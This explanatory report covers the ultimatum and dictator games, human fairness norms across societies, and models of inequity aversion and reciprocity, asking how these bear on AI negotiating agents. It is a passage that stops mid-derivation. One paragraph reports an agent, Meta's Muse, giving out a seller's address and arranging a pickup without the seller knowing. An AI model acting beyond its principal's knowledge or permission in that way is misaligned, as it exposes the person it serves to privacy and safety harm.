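# AI bargaining norms and the human evidence on fairness

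## What is a bargaining norm, and why test it with the ultimatum game?

A bargaining norm is a shared expectation about which divisions and tactics are acceptable, backed by a readiness to refuse or punish breaches. The economist Werner Güth and two colleagues ran the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982, and the game has since become a standard way to study these norms. One player, the proposer, offers a way to split a sum of money between the two of them. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, even though they lose money by doing so. Software agents now buy and negotiate on people's behalf, and who gains from their deals depends partly on whether the agents also reject low offers.

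Being willing to refuse low offers helps a responder when the proposer expects it and hurts when the proposer doesn't. If the two are splitting $100, a proposer who knows the responder will accept anything offers $1 and keeps $99. A proposer who knows the responder will refuse less than $30 offers $30 and keeps $70, because a lower offer would leave both with nothing. The second responder earns thirty times as much as the first. But if the proposer guesses wrong and offers $20, the responder who accepts anything gets $20, while the one who insists on $30 gets nothing and costs the proposer $80.

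### Two games and their vocabulary

A responder's minimum acceptable offer is the smallest share they will accept. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) uses p for the proposer's offer and q for the responder's minimum, so they have a deal when p is at least q. The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if they make no deal, which in this game is zero for both. The surplus is the total gain from a deal over the disagreement outcome, here the whole $100.

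The same quantities exist in ordinary haggling but are harder to see. If a seller would rather keep a bicycle than take less than $200 for it, and a buyer would pay up to $300, the surplus is $100. A price of $250 splits it evenly, and a price of $205 gives nearly all of it to the buyer. Neither knows the other's limit, so an outsider who watches the talks break down cannot tell whether someone took offence or there was no surplus. In the ultimatum game, the experimenter fixes the surplus and tells both players what it is, so a responder who rejects an offer of $20 has knowingly given up $20.

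The dictator game is the same division task, except that the responder cannot reject the offer. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) explains how comparing the two games helps identify a proposer's motives. A self-interested proposer in a dictator game gives nothing, so a gift in a one-off game suggests some other motive. In the ultimatum game, even a selfish proposer has reason to make an offer that looks fair, because the responder might refuse. If a proposer offers $40 when the responder can refuse and gives $10 when the responder can't, fear of refusal probably accounts for most of the $40.

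Small changes in the rules can alter what a rejection means. In the 2023 paper's version of the ultimatum game, a receiver who rejects an offer loses their share, but the proposer keeps theirs. Because a rejection doesn't punish the proposer, rejection rates from this version aren't comparable to those from the standard game, even though both games have the same name.

### Why a self-interested responder takes one dollar

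Game theorists solve the ultimatum game from its last move. Call the offer s, in whole dollars out of 100. Once the offer is on the table, the responder chooses between s and 0, and a responder who cares only about money accepts any s of 1 or more. The proposer can work this out in advance. An accepted offer leaves the proposer with 100 − s, so the proposer wants the smallest s that the responder will take, and offers $1. (An offer of $0 leaves the responder indifferent, so there is a second solution in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts it anyway.)

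This method is called backward induction. It yields a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of plans in which each player's plan is the best available at every point the game could reach, even those it never does.

If a responder plans to refuse anything below $30 and a proposer plans to offer $30, neither can gain by changing only their own plan, because a lower offer would earn the proposer nothing and the responder already gets the $30. This makes the pair of plans a Nash equilibrium, and the same holds if both plans use $10 or $60 instead. Subgame perfection rules out all of these equilibria. If the proposer did offer $20, refusing would leave the responder with nothing instead of $20, so a responder who cared only about money would not carry out the threat to refuse.

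All this assumes that the two players meet only once. Suppose instead that they meet repeatedly, and that the proposer keeps offering $20 if the responder accepts it but offers $30 from then on if the responder refuses. Refusing costs the responder $20 today and earns $10 more in each later round, so it pays if more than two rounds remain. If another round always follows with probability δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), and refusing pays when δ is above two thirds. Reputation works the same way, except that the later offers come from new proposers who have heard about the refusal. The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Refusing in that round can't raise later offers, so the proposer offers $1 whatever happened before. Refusing in the second-to-last round therefore can't raise later offers either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier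 round, back to the first.

It is unclear which case applies to an AI model. A shopper's agent may bargain with a given seller once, while copies of the same model bargain with that seller thousands of times on behalf of other shoppers. The game is then one-shot for the shopper but repeated for a seller who keeps records.

### Preference, strategy and norm

A responder who rejects $20 may be acting on a preference, disliking the unequal outcome enough to give up $20 to avoid it. Economists call one common form of this preference inequity aversion. The rejection may also be a strategy, if the responder cares only about money and expects the refusal to bring better offers later. Or the responder may be following a norm that nobody in the group accepts less than $30. Everyone in the group knows this norm, so proposers who offer less should expect to leave with nothing.

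The three responders look the same from outside until circumstances change. If they know that no further round will follow and that nobody will ever learn of their choice, the strategist accepts the offer while the person with the preference still refuses. If they move to a town where $20 is the customary offer, the follower of the norm starts to accept. A single game can therefore record a rejection without showing which of the three reasons was behind it.

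Unlike a preference, which one agent can hold alone, a norm requires a population, because it consists partly of what members expect of one another. These expectations can change what people offer. Suppose a proposer dividing $100 believes that a fraction r of responders refuse less than $30 and that the rest accept anything. An offer of $1 then earns the proposer $99(1 − r) on average, while an offer of $30 earns a certain $70. The larger offer is better once r exceeds about 29 per cent. At that point, all responders are offered $30, although about 70 per cent of them would have accepted $1.

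*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* models a population that mixes humans with AI agents, which follow a fixed, unconditionally fair rule. Fair AI receivers raise fairness across the population significantly more than fair AI proposers do. This result comes from a mathematical model, not a trial with real people, but it also fits the idea that norms depend mainly on those who can refuse.

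Beliefs about the other side matter too. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), human participants consistently proposed fair trades although the incentives did not require it. They may have assumed that their counterparts were other people who value fairness, an explanation the paper suggests but does not test. If so, the same people might bargain differently when they know they face a machine.

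### Two ways an AI agent could acquire a norm

Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then adjust them in post-training, partly using human ratings of their answers. Human writing is full of haggling, insults and fair shares, so a model trained on it might be expected to bargain roughly as people do and reject the offers that people reject. But if raters prefer an agreeable assistant, training on their ratings may instead produce a model that accepts low offers such as the $20.

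The other route is to reward the agent for its payoff. The agent plays many negotiations, and training strengthens whatever earned the most. The result depends on the opponents, so the agent won't necessarily learn the textbook solution of offering $1 and accepting $1, even though fairness isn't part of the reward. An agent that trains against responders who refuse less than $30 will learn to offer $30. An agent whose refusals bring better offers later in training can learn to refuse low offers. Either would look as if it had a sense of fairness, although training rewarded only the money it earned.

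Existing research gives some support to both first guesses. The literature review in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites Bhattacharya and colleagues as finding that fairness in language-model bargaining emerges from pretraining, the text-prediction stage. It cites Lewis and colleagues for evidence that fine-tuning for reward destroyed the symmetry between the two sides in the Deal or No Deal negotiation task. But it also cites Zhang and colleagues, whose decentralised agents converged on equitable splits where market mechanisms selected for such splits, so training for payoff does not always produce lopsided deals.

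Which route prevails would also affect human negotiators. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* contrasts language models that concede readily with agents that optimise hard and extract what they can. People may reasonably push harder once they learn that they face a model that concedes readily, and repeated dealings with hard optimisers may wear down people's own fairness norms. Commercial models today go through some of each kind of training, so the two routes are best seen as pressures on the same system.

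### Where the question came from

Jesse Clifton wrote the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation concerned with preventing conflict between advanced AI systems. Clifton asked whether training AI agents among other agents would produce human-like bargaining, including the costly punishment of those who seem to act unfairly. He also asked whether classical game theory, which reasons from self-interest as in the derivation above, would predict such agents' behaviour better or worse than behavioural game theory, which starts from how people actually play. Clifton further considered systems that learn from people by imitating them, seeking their approval or inferring their preferences.

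The agenda is mainly about catastrophe, and it uses the ultimatum game as a small model of a threat. Clifton pointed out that refusing an unfair split is equivalent to carrying out a threat in a one-shot game. In both cases, a player accepts a loss to impose one on the other player, when it is too late to change that player's choice. AI systems that refused unfair splits as humans do would be harder to exploit. But they would also sometimes destroy value that a calmer negotiator would have kept, which could be disastrous if the stakes were high enough.

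Clifton also noted two ways AI systems might differ from people here. They may have partial access to one another's internal workings, so a proposer could read a responder's threshold instead of guessing it, which would make the costly mistake with the $20 offer rarer. But they lack the evolved signals, such as visible anger, that people use to convince others they are ready to refuse, and this would make the mistake more common.

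In 2020 these were questions about future systems. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to subscribers who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes how they can browse, send email and make purchases for a user. They compete with Meta's Muse and a similar product from the startup Instinct. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) recounts how Muse negotiated a price with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup, all without the seller realising that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) treated the case as a matter of privacy, but it is also an early instance of an agent making a deal for its principal, the person it negotiates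 for.

Many purchases involve no haggling, but a posted price is still a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the shop as proposer and the agent as responder, except that the buyer can usually go elsewhere. Shops can also refuse to deal with agents. According to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026), some retail sites accept AI shoppers and others, including Amazon, block them.

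### What it would mean for human evidence to predict AI behaviour

The average split is the easiest thing to compare. If people offer 40 per cent on average and a model does too, the human figure has predicted the model's in a weak sense. But the average doesn't show how much offers vary, and it reflects both generosity and the proposer's guess about what the responder will accept.

A stricter test is the rejection curve, the share of responders who reject at each size of offer. Suppose two responders face offers of $10, $20, $30 and $40 out of $100. The first refuses everything under $30, and the second tosses a coin each time. Both accept half the offers on average, but a proposer does best to offer the first $30 and the second $10. Offering the second responder $10 earns the proposer an expected $45, compared with $35 for offering $30. Some early language models behaved much like the second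 responder. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) compared simulated and human acceptance rates for every whole-dollar offer out of $10, and the smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate.

Human evidence could also predict how behaviour shifts with the stakes and the setting. Clifton raised sensitivity to stakes as an open question, since behaviour over a few dollars may not predict behaviour when much more is at risk. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how consistent a model's offers were as the sum rose from 2 to 10, with 100 repetitions of each set-up, but that range is narrow. It is also hard to say what counts as a stake for a model. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) describes a $100 game in a few sentences and has the model, as responder, state the smallest amount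 it would accept. A model that answers "$30" gives up nothing, whereas a person who turns down $20 loses $20, as does the principal of a real agent that turns it down.

In the most demanding sense of "predict", the model refuses offers for the same reason that people do. Fitting a human theory to a model's choices does not establish this. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimates a model's inequity aversion from the lowest offer it accepts more than half the time. If that threshold is $30 of $100, the responder ends up $40 behind the proposer. If each dollar behind takes α dollars off the value of the offer, the responder is indifferent when 40α = 30, so α = 0.75. That is within the range of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 that the paper gives as typical of people. But any threshold below half converts into some value of α, whether the model dislikes inequality, imitates people who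 do, or has learned in training that refusing is rewarded.

The difference shows up when the model or its situation changes. A model that refuses low offers because people in its training text often refused them may stop once a developer trains it to close deals. One that learned to refuse because refusing led to higher offers may stop when it meets opponents who never raise their offers.

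## How do people in different societies treat unfair offers?

In their 1982 experiment, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had people divide sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) reports that proposers in that experiment offered 36.7 per cent of the sum on average, and that responders rejected just under 10 per cent of the offers. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Both sides departed from the textbook solution. But the experiment took place in a single country and the sums were small, so people might have behaved differently elsewhere or with more money at stake.

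### Students in many countries

*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compares how people played the ultimatum game in those four cities. Differences between cities might come from the translation, the currency or the experimenter's manner rather than from norms, so the researchers also had people in each city trade in a market with several players. The market results converged on the theoretical equilibrium everywhere, but the bargaining results did not, and they differed by place. Offers were higher in the United States and Yugoslavia than in Japan, and higher in Japan than in Israel. Roth and his co-authors reasoned that language, currency and experimenter could not explain these differences, since they had made no difference in the market. The argument is good but not conclusive, because competition leaves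 traders little room to vary, so a clumsy translation could affect the bargaining without affecting the market.

The ranking of countries was also inconsistent across studies. In 1999, Buchan and colleagues found that students in Pennsylvania offered less than students in Tokyo, the reverse of the earlier result. Oosterbeek and colleagues point out that an experiment in one city per country cannot show whether Pittsburgh differs more from Tokyo than from New York.

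A meta-analysis pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, including only standard ultimatum games played for real money. The average offer was 40 per cent of the sum, and the average rejection rate was 16 per cent. Rejection rates varied more than offers. The average offer in a single experiment ranged from 26 to 58 per cent, and the rejection rate ranged from zero to 40 per cent.

After allowing for the size of the sum and other design features, Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant differences in offers between world regions, but responders did differ. Compared with responders in the eastern United States, those in the western states rejected offers about 7 percentage points less often, and those in Asia about 13 points more often. Much of the Asian difference may come from Papua New Guinea, where both results are from small village societies with a very unusual pattern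 of refusal. The average rejection rate was 34 per cent there, compared with 19 per cent in Japan, 15 per cent in Indonesia and 5 per cent in Mongolia, the other countries in the Asian group, and 17 per cent in the eastern United States.

Researchers mostly failed to find cultural traits that explain the differences. National scores for individualism, acceptance of hierarchy, trust and enthusiasm for competition did not predict offers or rejections, and neither did average income or inequality. The exception was respect for authority, as offers were lower in countries that scored higher on it. But this result rests partly on Peru, which has the highest authority score in the data and whose only result comes from the Machiguenga, an Amazonian people whom a national opinion survey hardly describes.

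Rejection rates also vary with how experimenters ask the question. Some show responders an actual offer, while others ask beforehand for the minimum offer they would accept, which economists call the strategy method. Rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher with the strategy method. Researchers who ask an AI model for its minimum acceptable offer should therefore compare its answer with those of people who were asked the same question, not with the overall rejection rate of 16 per cent.

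A much larger body of student data comes from MobLab, a platform on which economics instructors run standard experiments in class. By 2020 it held about 10,500 ultimatum offers, roughly half from one-off games and half from repeated games with a fixed partner. Every class used nearly the same screens and rules, so the protocol is unlikely to explain differences between countries. One weakness is that most students played for no money, although their offers were close to those in paid experiments. The average offer was lowest in Spain, at between 25 and 30 per cent, and highest in Canada and parts of the United States, at about 37 per cent. Sampling error accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation among the country averages. Some of the rest comes from what the students were studying. All the Spanish players were in game theory classes, and game theory students offered over 5 percentage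 points less than students in introductory economics. Responders in different countries accepted offers of a given size at much the same rate.

The meta-analysis found the opposite pattern, with regions differing in rejections but not in offers. Student experiments therefore give a reliable average but don't reliably rank countries. In the classroom data, responders tended to be more willing to accept a given offer in places where proposers offered less, which hints at shared norms. The rank correlation is −0.53, but with only ten countries and regions, it could well be due to chance.

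The classroom data are more convincing about the even split. In one-off games, the acceptance rate jumps by about 16 percentage points at exactly half, on top of its gradual rise with offer size. Responders also took 7.1 seconds on average to answer an even offer and 10.7 seconds to answer an offer of 49 per cent. A proposer dividing $100 who offers $49 instead of $50 keeps one more dollar if the offer is accepted, but loses about $8 on average through the extra refusals.

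### Fifteen small-scale societies

University students resemble one another in age and schooling, and nearly all live in market economies. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered 26 per cent on average, and the most common offer was 15 per cent. More than three quarters of offers were below 30 per cent, yet responders rejected only one of 21 offers.

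Twenty-one pairs is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out that Machiguenga responders refuse low offers as often as students do. Students refuse an offer of 20 per cent about half the time. Ten Machiguenga responders were offered 20 per cent or less, and one refused. If each had been as likely to refuse as to accept, one refusal or none would occur only about once in a hundred experiments.

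The finding led to a much larger project, in which twelve field researchers ran the game in fifteen societies across twelve countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results, and *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (2005) gave a fuller account. The societies included foragers, nomadic herders, small farmers and people who clear and burn forest to plant gardens. In all, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for the local equivalent of at least a day's wages. The table shows nine of the societies. It includes the project's scores for how much making a living there depends on cooperation outside the family and how much people live by buying and selling (market integration).

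| Society | Country and livelihood | Mean offer | Offers rejected | Cooperation score | Market score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Indonesia, whale hunting | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) | 7 | 9 |
| Aché | Paraguay, gardening and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 | 6 | 5 |
| Orma | Kenya, herding | 44% | 2 of 56 | 2 | 9.25 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 | 3 | 4.75 |
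| Gnau | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 | 5 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia, gardening | 37% | 0 of 70 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Hadza | Tanzania, foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Machiguenga | Peru, gardening | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Quichua | Ecuador, gardening | 25% | 0 of 14 | 1 | 2 |

In about half of the fifteen societies, responders behaved roughly as a self-interested player would. The Tsimane are the clearest case: almost half of their 70 offers were at or below 30 per cent, and responders accepted every one. Other low rejection rates are less informative. Aché responders also accepted every offer, but nearly all of them were offered close to half. Kazakh herders in Mongolia rejected none of ten offers, but a population that rejected a quarter of such offers would still accept all ten about one time in eighteen.

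The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers that gave them 20 per cent or less, which is close to the student rate. Many Au and Gnau proposers offered more than half, and responders refused these offers nearly as often as low ones, a pattern rare among students. In their villages, as in much of Melanesia, accepting a gift creates a strong obligation to repay, at a time and in a form that the giver may choose. An anonymous player in a one-off game could not collect such a debt, but people who grew up with the custom may still have been wary of a large gift.

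Proposers in all fifteen societies generally offered more than the smallest possible amount. To see whether fear of rejection explained this, Henrich and colleagues estimated the offer that would have earned a proposer the most money, given how responders in the same society had behaved. The average offer was higher than this in every society where they could make the estimate, and clearly higher in about half of them. Ordinary risk aversion does not seem to explain these high offers. The Shona, farmers in Zimbabwe, would have needed the least extreme risk aversion, but even they would have had to value an even chance of keeping $9 out of $10 at about four cents. In direct tests, Mapuche farmers in Chile and Sangu farmers and herders in Tanzania preferred risky gambles to safe ones.

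A better explanation may be that proposers did not know how often people would refuse and assumed the worst. In several societies, the average offer was just above the highest offer that the most pessimistic reading of the rejections would justify. Among the Machiguenga, for example, the average offer was 26 per cent and the highest justifiable offer was 25 per cent.

Three of the societies also played the dictator game. On average, Orma dictators gave 31 per cent, the Tsimane 32 per cent and the Hadza 20 per cent. Student dictators most often give nothing, but few or none did so in these societies. The Hadza gave 60 per cent as much as they had offered in the ultimatum game. The Tsimane gave 86 per cent as much, so fear of refusal can explain little of their ultimatum offers.

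The Achuar and Quichua of Conambo, Ecuador, live alongside each other and often intermarry. The researcher there paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of a refusal. Yet the Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25 per cent. The two groups may have held different beliefs about who would refuse.

### How far markets and cooperation explain the differences

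The researchers scored the societies at a meeting after the fieldwork. They discussed each trait, then stood in a line and compared the people they had studied with those studied by their neighbours in the line, changing places until nobody needed to move. The market score in the table averages three of these rankings: how often people trade, how large their settlements are, and how much decision-making happens above the household. The cooperation score ranks societies by how much people depend on others outside their close family to make a living. Whale hunters need a large crew, for instance, whereas a Machiguenga family can feed itself.

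Offers rose with both scores. The fitted equation is

mean offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation score + 1.2 × market score.

For Lamalera, this gives a predicted mean offer of 26.1 + 14.7 + 10.8, or about 52 per cent, compared with an actual mean of 57 per cent. For the Machiguenga, it predicts about 34 per cent, compared with an actual 26 per cent. The two scores account for 47 per cent of the variance in average offers between societies, a large share for such crude measures.

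But the equation describes fewer than twenty groups, and the researchers who ranked them had already seen how their own subjects played. They did ask an outside expert who did not know the results to rank the societies' political complexity, and his ranking correlated at 0.9 with Henrich's, which is reassuring about that one measure. Henrich and his co-authors still say they cannot determine the direction of cause. Regular trade may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, or people who already do so may find it easier to build markets.

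The relation also largely disappears within each society. In six of the groups, people who worked for wages offered no more than their neighbours, and only the Orma showed a clear effect. Among the Tsimane, a village's distance from the market town did not predict offers, although offers did vary by village. Sex, age, schooling and wealth were also poor predictors.

A proposer's society explained only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers. If markets and cooperation explain about half of that, they account for something like 6 per cent of the total. Market integration may therefore explain differences between societies well, but it predicts an individual's offer very poorly.

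Henrich and a larger team later ran a second round of experiments and published results in 2006 and 2010. The 2006 work studied costly punishment, including a game in which an onlooker can pay to fine a stingy player. People in every society were willing to punish unequal divisions at their own expense, but their willingness varied greatly. For the 2010 work, the team replaced the ranking exercise with a direct measure of market integration, the share of food energy that households bought. Offers were again more equal in communities that bought more of their food, and they were also more equal among people who followed a world religion. People in larger communities punished more. The link with markets is more credible because it held under a better measure, but it is still a correlation.

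### Do the games measure norms that people live by?

Some players recognised their own customs in the experiments. The Orma also played a public goods game, in which people pay into a common pot that the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. They named it after the *harambee*, a collection that Orma households make for a road or a school, and gave 58 per cent of their money on average. In Lamalera a designated person divides each whale into set portions for the crew and others, and 63 per cent of proposers there split the money equally. The Hadza's low offers and frequent refusals fit how they share meat. They often complain about sharing it, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak meat into camp.

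Most of these parallels are interpretations made after the results were in, and an ethnographer who knows a society well can probably find some custom to match any result. The Aché, for example, offered close to half, which Henrich and his co-authors connect with the Aché habit of sharing meat. But the researcher had explained the game to them by comparing it with how they share the fat of hunted animals, and that comparison could have produced the same offers.

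People who make low offers may still be generous in daily life. According to an article in Evonomics, these games measure "market norms" for brief cash dealings with strangers, and someone who keeps the money may be favouring family and friends. On this view, a Machiguenga proposer either has no norm for the situation or has one that requires only a small offer. However, some evidence suggests that the games measure a more general tendency. Societies with higher ultimatum offers also tended to contribute more in the public goods game, with a correlation of 0.79, though only six societies had played both.

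The experimenters may also have contributed to the differences, because most had lived with the people they tested. Henrich checked this by running the Machiguenga version of the experiment with graduate students in Los Angeles who knew him and would meet him again. They offered 48 per cent on average. He obtained 34 per cent with the same procedure among the Mapuche, so his presence alone did not determine the result. Offers also showed no consistent relation to how long a researcher had spent in the field. But the two Mongolian groups shared an experimenter and played alike, as did the Au and Gnau. Henrich and his co-authors accept that they cannot entirely rule out an experimenter effect, but it would have to be very large to produce the whole range from 25 to 57 per cent.

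### When more money is at stake

Refusing 20 per cent of a small sum costs a player little, but Henrich and his co-authors reviewed earlier experiments and judged that larger sums don't change behaviour much. The basic results held even when players divided three months' income, and some Americans playing for $400 still refused offers of about 20 per cent. The meta-analysis differs slightly, with the predicted share offered falling by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest sums in its data and the largest, which was worth about 18 per cent of a country's yearly income per head. Rejections fall more, by about 18 points over the same range.

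Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested much higher stakes in an experiment in villages in northeast India, published in 2011. The 916 participants played for one of four sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, equal to 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*). As the sum grew, proposers offered more money but a smaller share, and responders became less likely to refuse a low offer. Rejections came close to zero at the highest stakes. A responder who refused 20 per cent of the smallest sum gave up about 20 minutes' pay, compared with 320 hours' pay, or eight weeks of full-time work, for refusing 20 per cent of the largest.

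The instructions may have contributed to the low refusal rate at high stakes. Andersen's team needed low offers to see who would refuse them, so they worded the instructions to encourage such offers. Proposers read that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount. This wording presented the game as a matter of money from the start, and players might have refused more often under neutral wording. Polachek and colleagues also cite a warning from Larney and colleagues (2019) that the sample was modest and that larger experiments should test the result. Refusals probably do fall as stakes rise, since the pooled data show the same pattern, but it is much less certain that they vanish at very high stakes.

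### Which regularities can serve as predictions

The safest prediction is that proposers in a new group of people will offer at least a quarter of the sum on average, and usually between a third and a half. No human society in these experiments had an average offer as low as 1 or 2 per cent. Students should average close to 40 per cent, with many offering exactly half.

Responders are harder to predict. In groups that refuse offers at all, responders should usually refuse low offers more often than high ones, but even this pattern can fail, as it does among the Au and Gnau. Refusal rates also differ between societies. Students reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time, while the Machiguenga and Tsimane almost always accept them. A rejection rate for such offers therefore means little without knowing which group it comes from.

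Larger stakes should reduce refusals more than they reduce the share offered. Market integration supports a weaker prediction that groups who trade more will offer more on average. It should not be used to predict how a single negotiator will behave. Regional rankings of students are too unreliable to predict anything.

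## What motives make people turn down money?

A student who refuses $20 out of $100 in a one-off, anonymous game loses $20 and cannot expect a better offer later. Researchers have proposed three main motives for refusing. The responder may dislike ending up with less than the proposer, may want to punish a proposer who chose to be unkind, or may not want to be treated as an inferior. All three motives lead to the same choice in the standard game, so experimenters change the rules so that the motives lead to different choices. The table shows how a responder with only one of the motives, held strongly, would respond to an offer of 20 per cent.

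| Motive | The proposer chooses the offer | A random draw sets the offer | The proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of inequality | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Punishing unkindness | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Protecting one's standing | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

People's actual choices do not match any single row.

### Dislike of inequality

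The best-known model of inequity aversion comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They assume that some people care about their own money and also about the gap between their payoff and the other player's. If a person receives x and the other player receives y, the person's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

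The weight α measures how much the person minds being behind, and β measures how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume β is no larger than α, because people generally mind being behind more. They also keep β below 1, since someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar. A purely selfish person has α = β = 0.

The model gives a responder's minimum acceptable offer directly. Let the sum be 1 and the responder's share be s, with s below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing leaves both players with nothing and no gap between them, so it is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if

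s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

Fehr and Schmidt used four values of α to describe a typical population.

| α | Minimum acceptable share | Gives up $1 if this costs the proposer at least | Assumed share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (never gives it up) | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | $3 | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | $2 | 30% |
| 4 | 44% | $1.25 | 10% |

These responders give even a selfish proposer a reason to be fairly generous. If the proposer has $100 to divide, 60 per cent of them accept an offer of $25, which earns the proposer $45 on average. If the proposer offers a third, 90 per cent accept and the average rises to $60. Everyone accepts $44.44, but that leaves the proposer only $55.56, so a selfish proposer does best to offer a third. A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half even without the threat of refusal, because they value closing the gap more than the money.

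The minimum acceptable share stays below one half however large α is. A responder offered more than half could achieve equality only by destroying the whole sum, which nobody with β below 1 would do. The model therefore cannot explain why Au and Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half.

Fehr and Schmidt chose the percentages in the table to match ultimatum game results, so the good fit there does not test the model. Applying the same percentages to other games is a better test, and they do well when players compete. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere (1997), several responders faced one proposer, and a random draw decided which of those who accepted got the deal. By the fifth round, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. The model can explain this without assuming that anyone stopped caring about fairness, because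 a refusal cannot prevent the unequal outcome if a rival is going to accept. With five responders drawn from the table, the chance that at least one has α = 0 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The experiment was small, but Roth and colleagues' market results also fit the model.

The model does worse in the dictator game. It predicts that dictators give either half or nothing, but in a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues about 60 per cent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt reply that replacing the straight-line penalty for being ahead with a curved one would solve the problem. This is reasonable, but makes the model easier to fit to any result. In 2010, the economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked objected that Fehr and Schmidt had picked their distribution of α and β without formally estimating it. Later estimates are mixed, and some put the average α much lower.

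Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a rival model in 2000, in which people care about their own money and their share of the total, and like an equal share best. With two players, it predicts much the same refusals as the Fehr-Schmidt model, because a player's share also determines the gap. The models differ when there are three players. Suppose a proposal gives $60 to Ann, $30 to Ben and nothing to Carl, and Ben can veto it, leaving all three with nothing. Ben has exactly a third of the total, so in the Bolton-Ockenfels model he accepts. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, he compares himself with each of the others and averages the results. If his α is 4, being $30 behind Ann lowers his utility by 4 × 30/2 = 60, twice what his $30 adds, so he vetoes the proposal.

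An AI agent would refuse offers for this reason only if its objective included a term that falls as the other side gets further ahead. It would also need to estimate the other side's payoff, which is usually hidden in ordinary haggling. A buyer's agent could easily refuse an even split because it overestimated the seller's gain. Such an agent would also demand much less when other buyers were ready to accept.

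### Punishing unkind intentions

In the inequity models, people care only about what each player ends up with. Matthew Rabin proposed in 1993 that people also respond to intentions, helping those who mean well and hurting those who mean harm. Economists call this reciprocity. Reciprocity is harder to model because it depends on what the responder thinks the proposer believed. An offer is unkind only if the proposer expected it to leave the responder badly off. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter, but left them out to keep their model simple enough for games with many players.

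In *A theory of reciprocity* (2006), Falk and Fischbacher began by asking 111 students in Zurich to rate how kind various divisions of 10 Swiss francs seemed, from −100 to +100. The students imagined that another person had chosen the division, and the researchers varied what else that person could have chosen. The table gives the average rating when the other person kept 8 francs and gave the student 2.

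| What the other person could have given | Average rating of giving 2 |
|---|---|
| Any whole number of francs from 0 to 10 | −71.9 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | −70.6 |
| 2 or 8 | −47.7 |
| Only 2 | −31.5 |
| Nothing more generous than 2 | −9.1 |

The students received the same 2 francs in every row. They judged the division much less harshly when the only alternative was to give away 8, presumably because few people expect a stranger to accept the smaller share of such an unequal split. When every alternative would have given them less, they hardly blamed the other person. But the rating was still clearly negative when the person had no choice, so the outcome itself also mattered.

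In Falk and Fischbacher's model, the kindness of an offer is an outcome term multiplied by an intention factor. The outcome term is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, and the intention factor is 1 for a fully intentional act and less than 1 otherwise. The ratings suggest that the factor is roughly 0.44 (−31.5 divided by −71.9) for a proposer with no choice, who therefore gets a little under half of the blame.

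A responder in this model gains from hurting a proposer who has been unkind. Leaving aside what the proposer expected, a responder offered a share s of 1 refuses if

ρ × ϑ × (1 − 2s) × (1 − s) > s.

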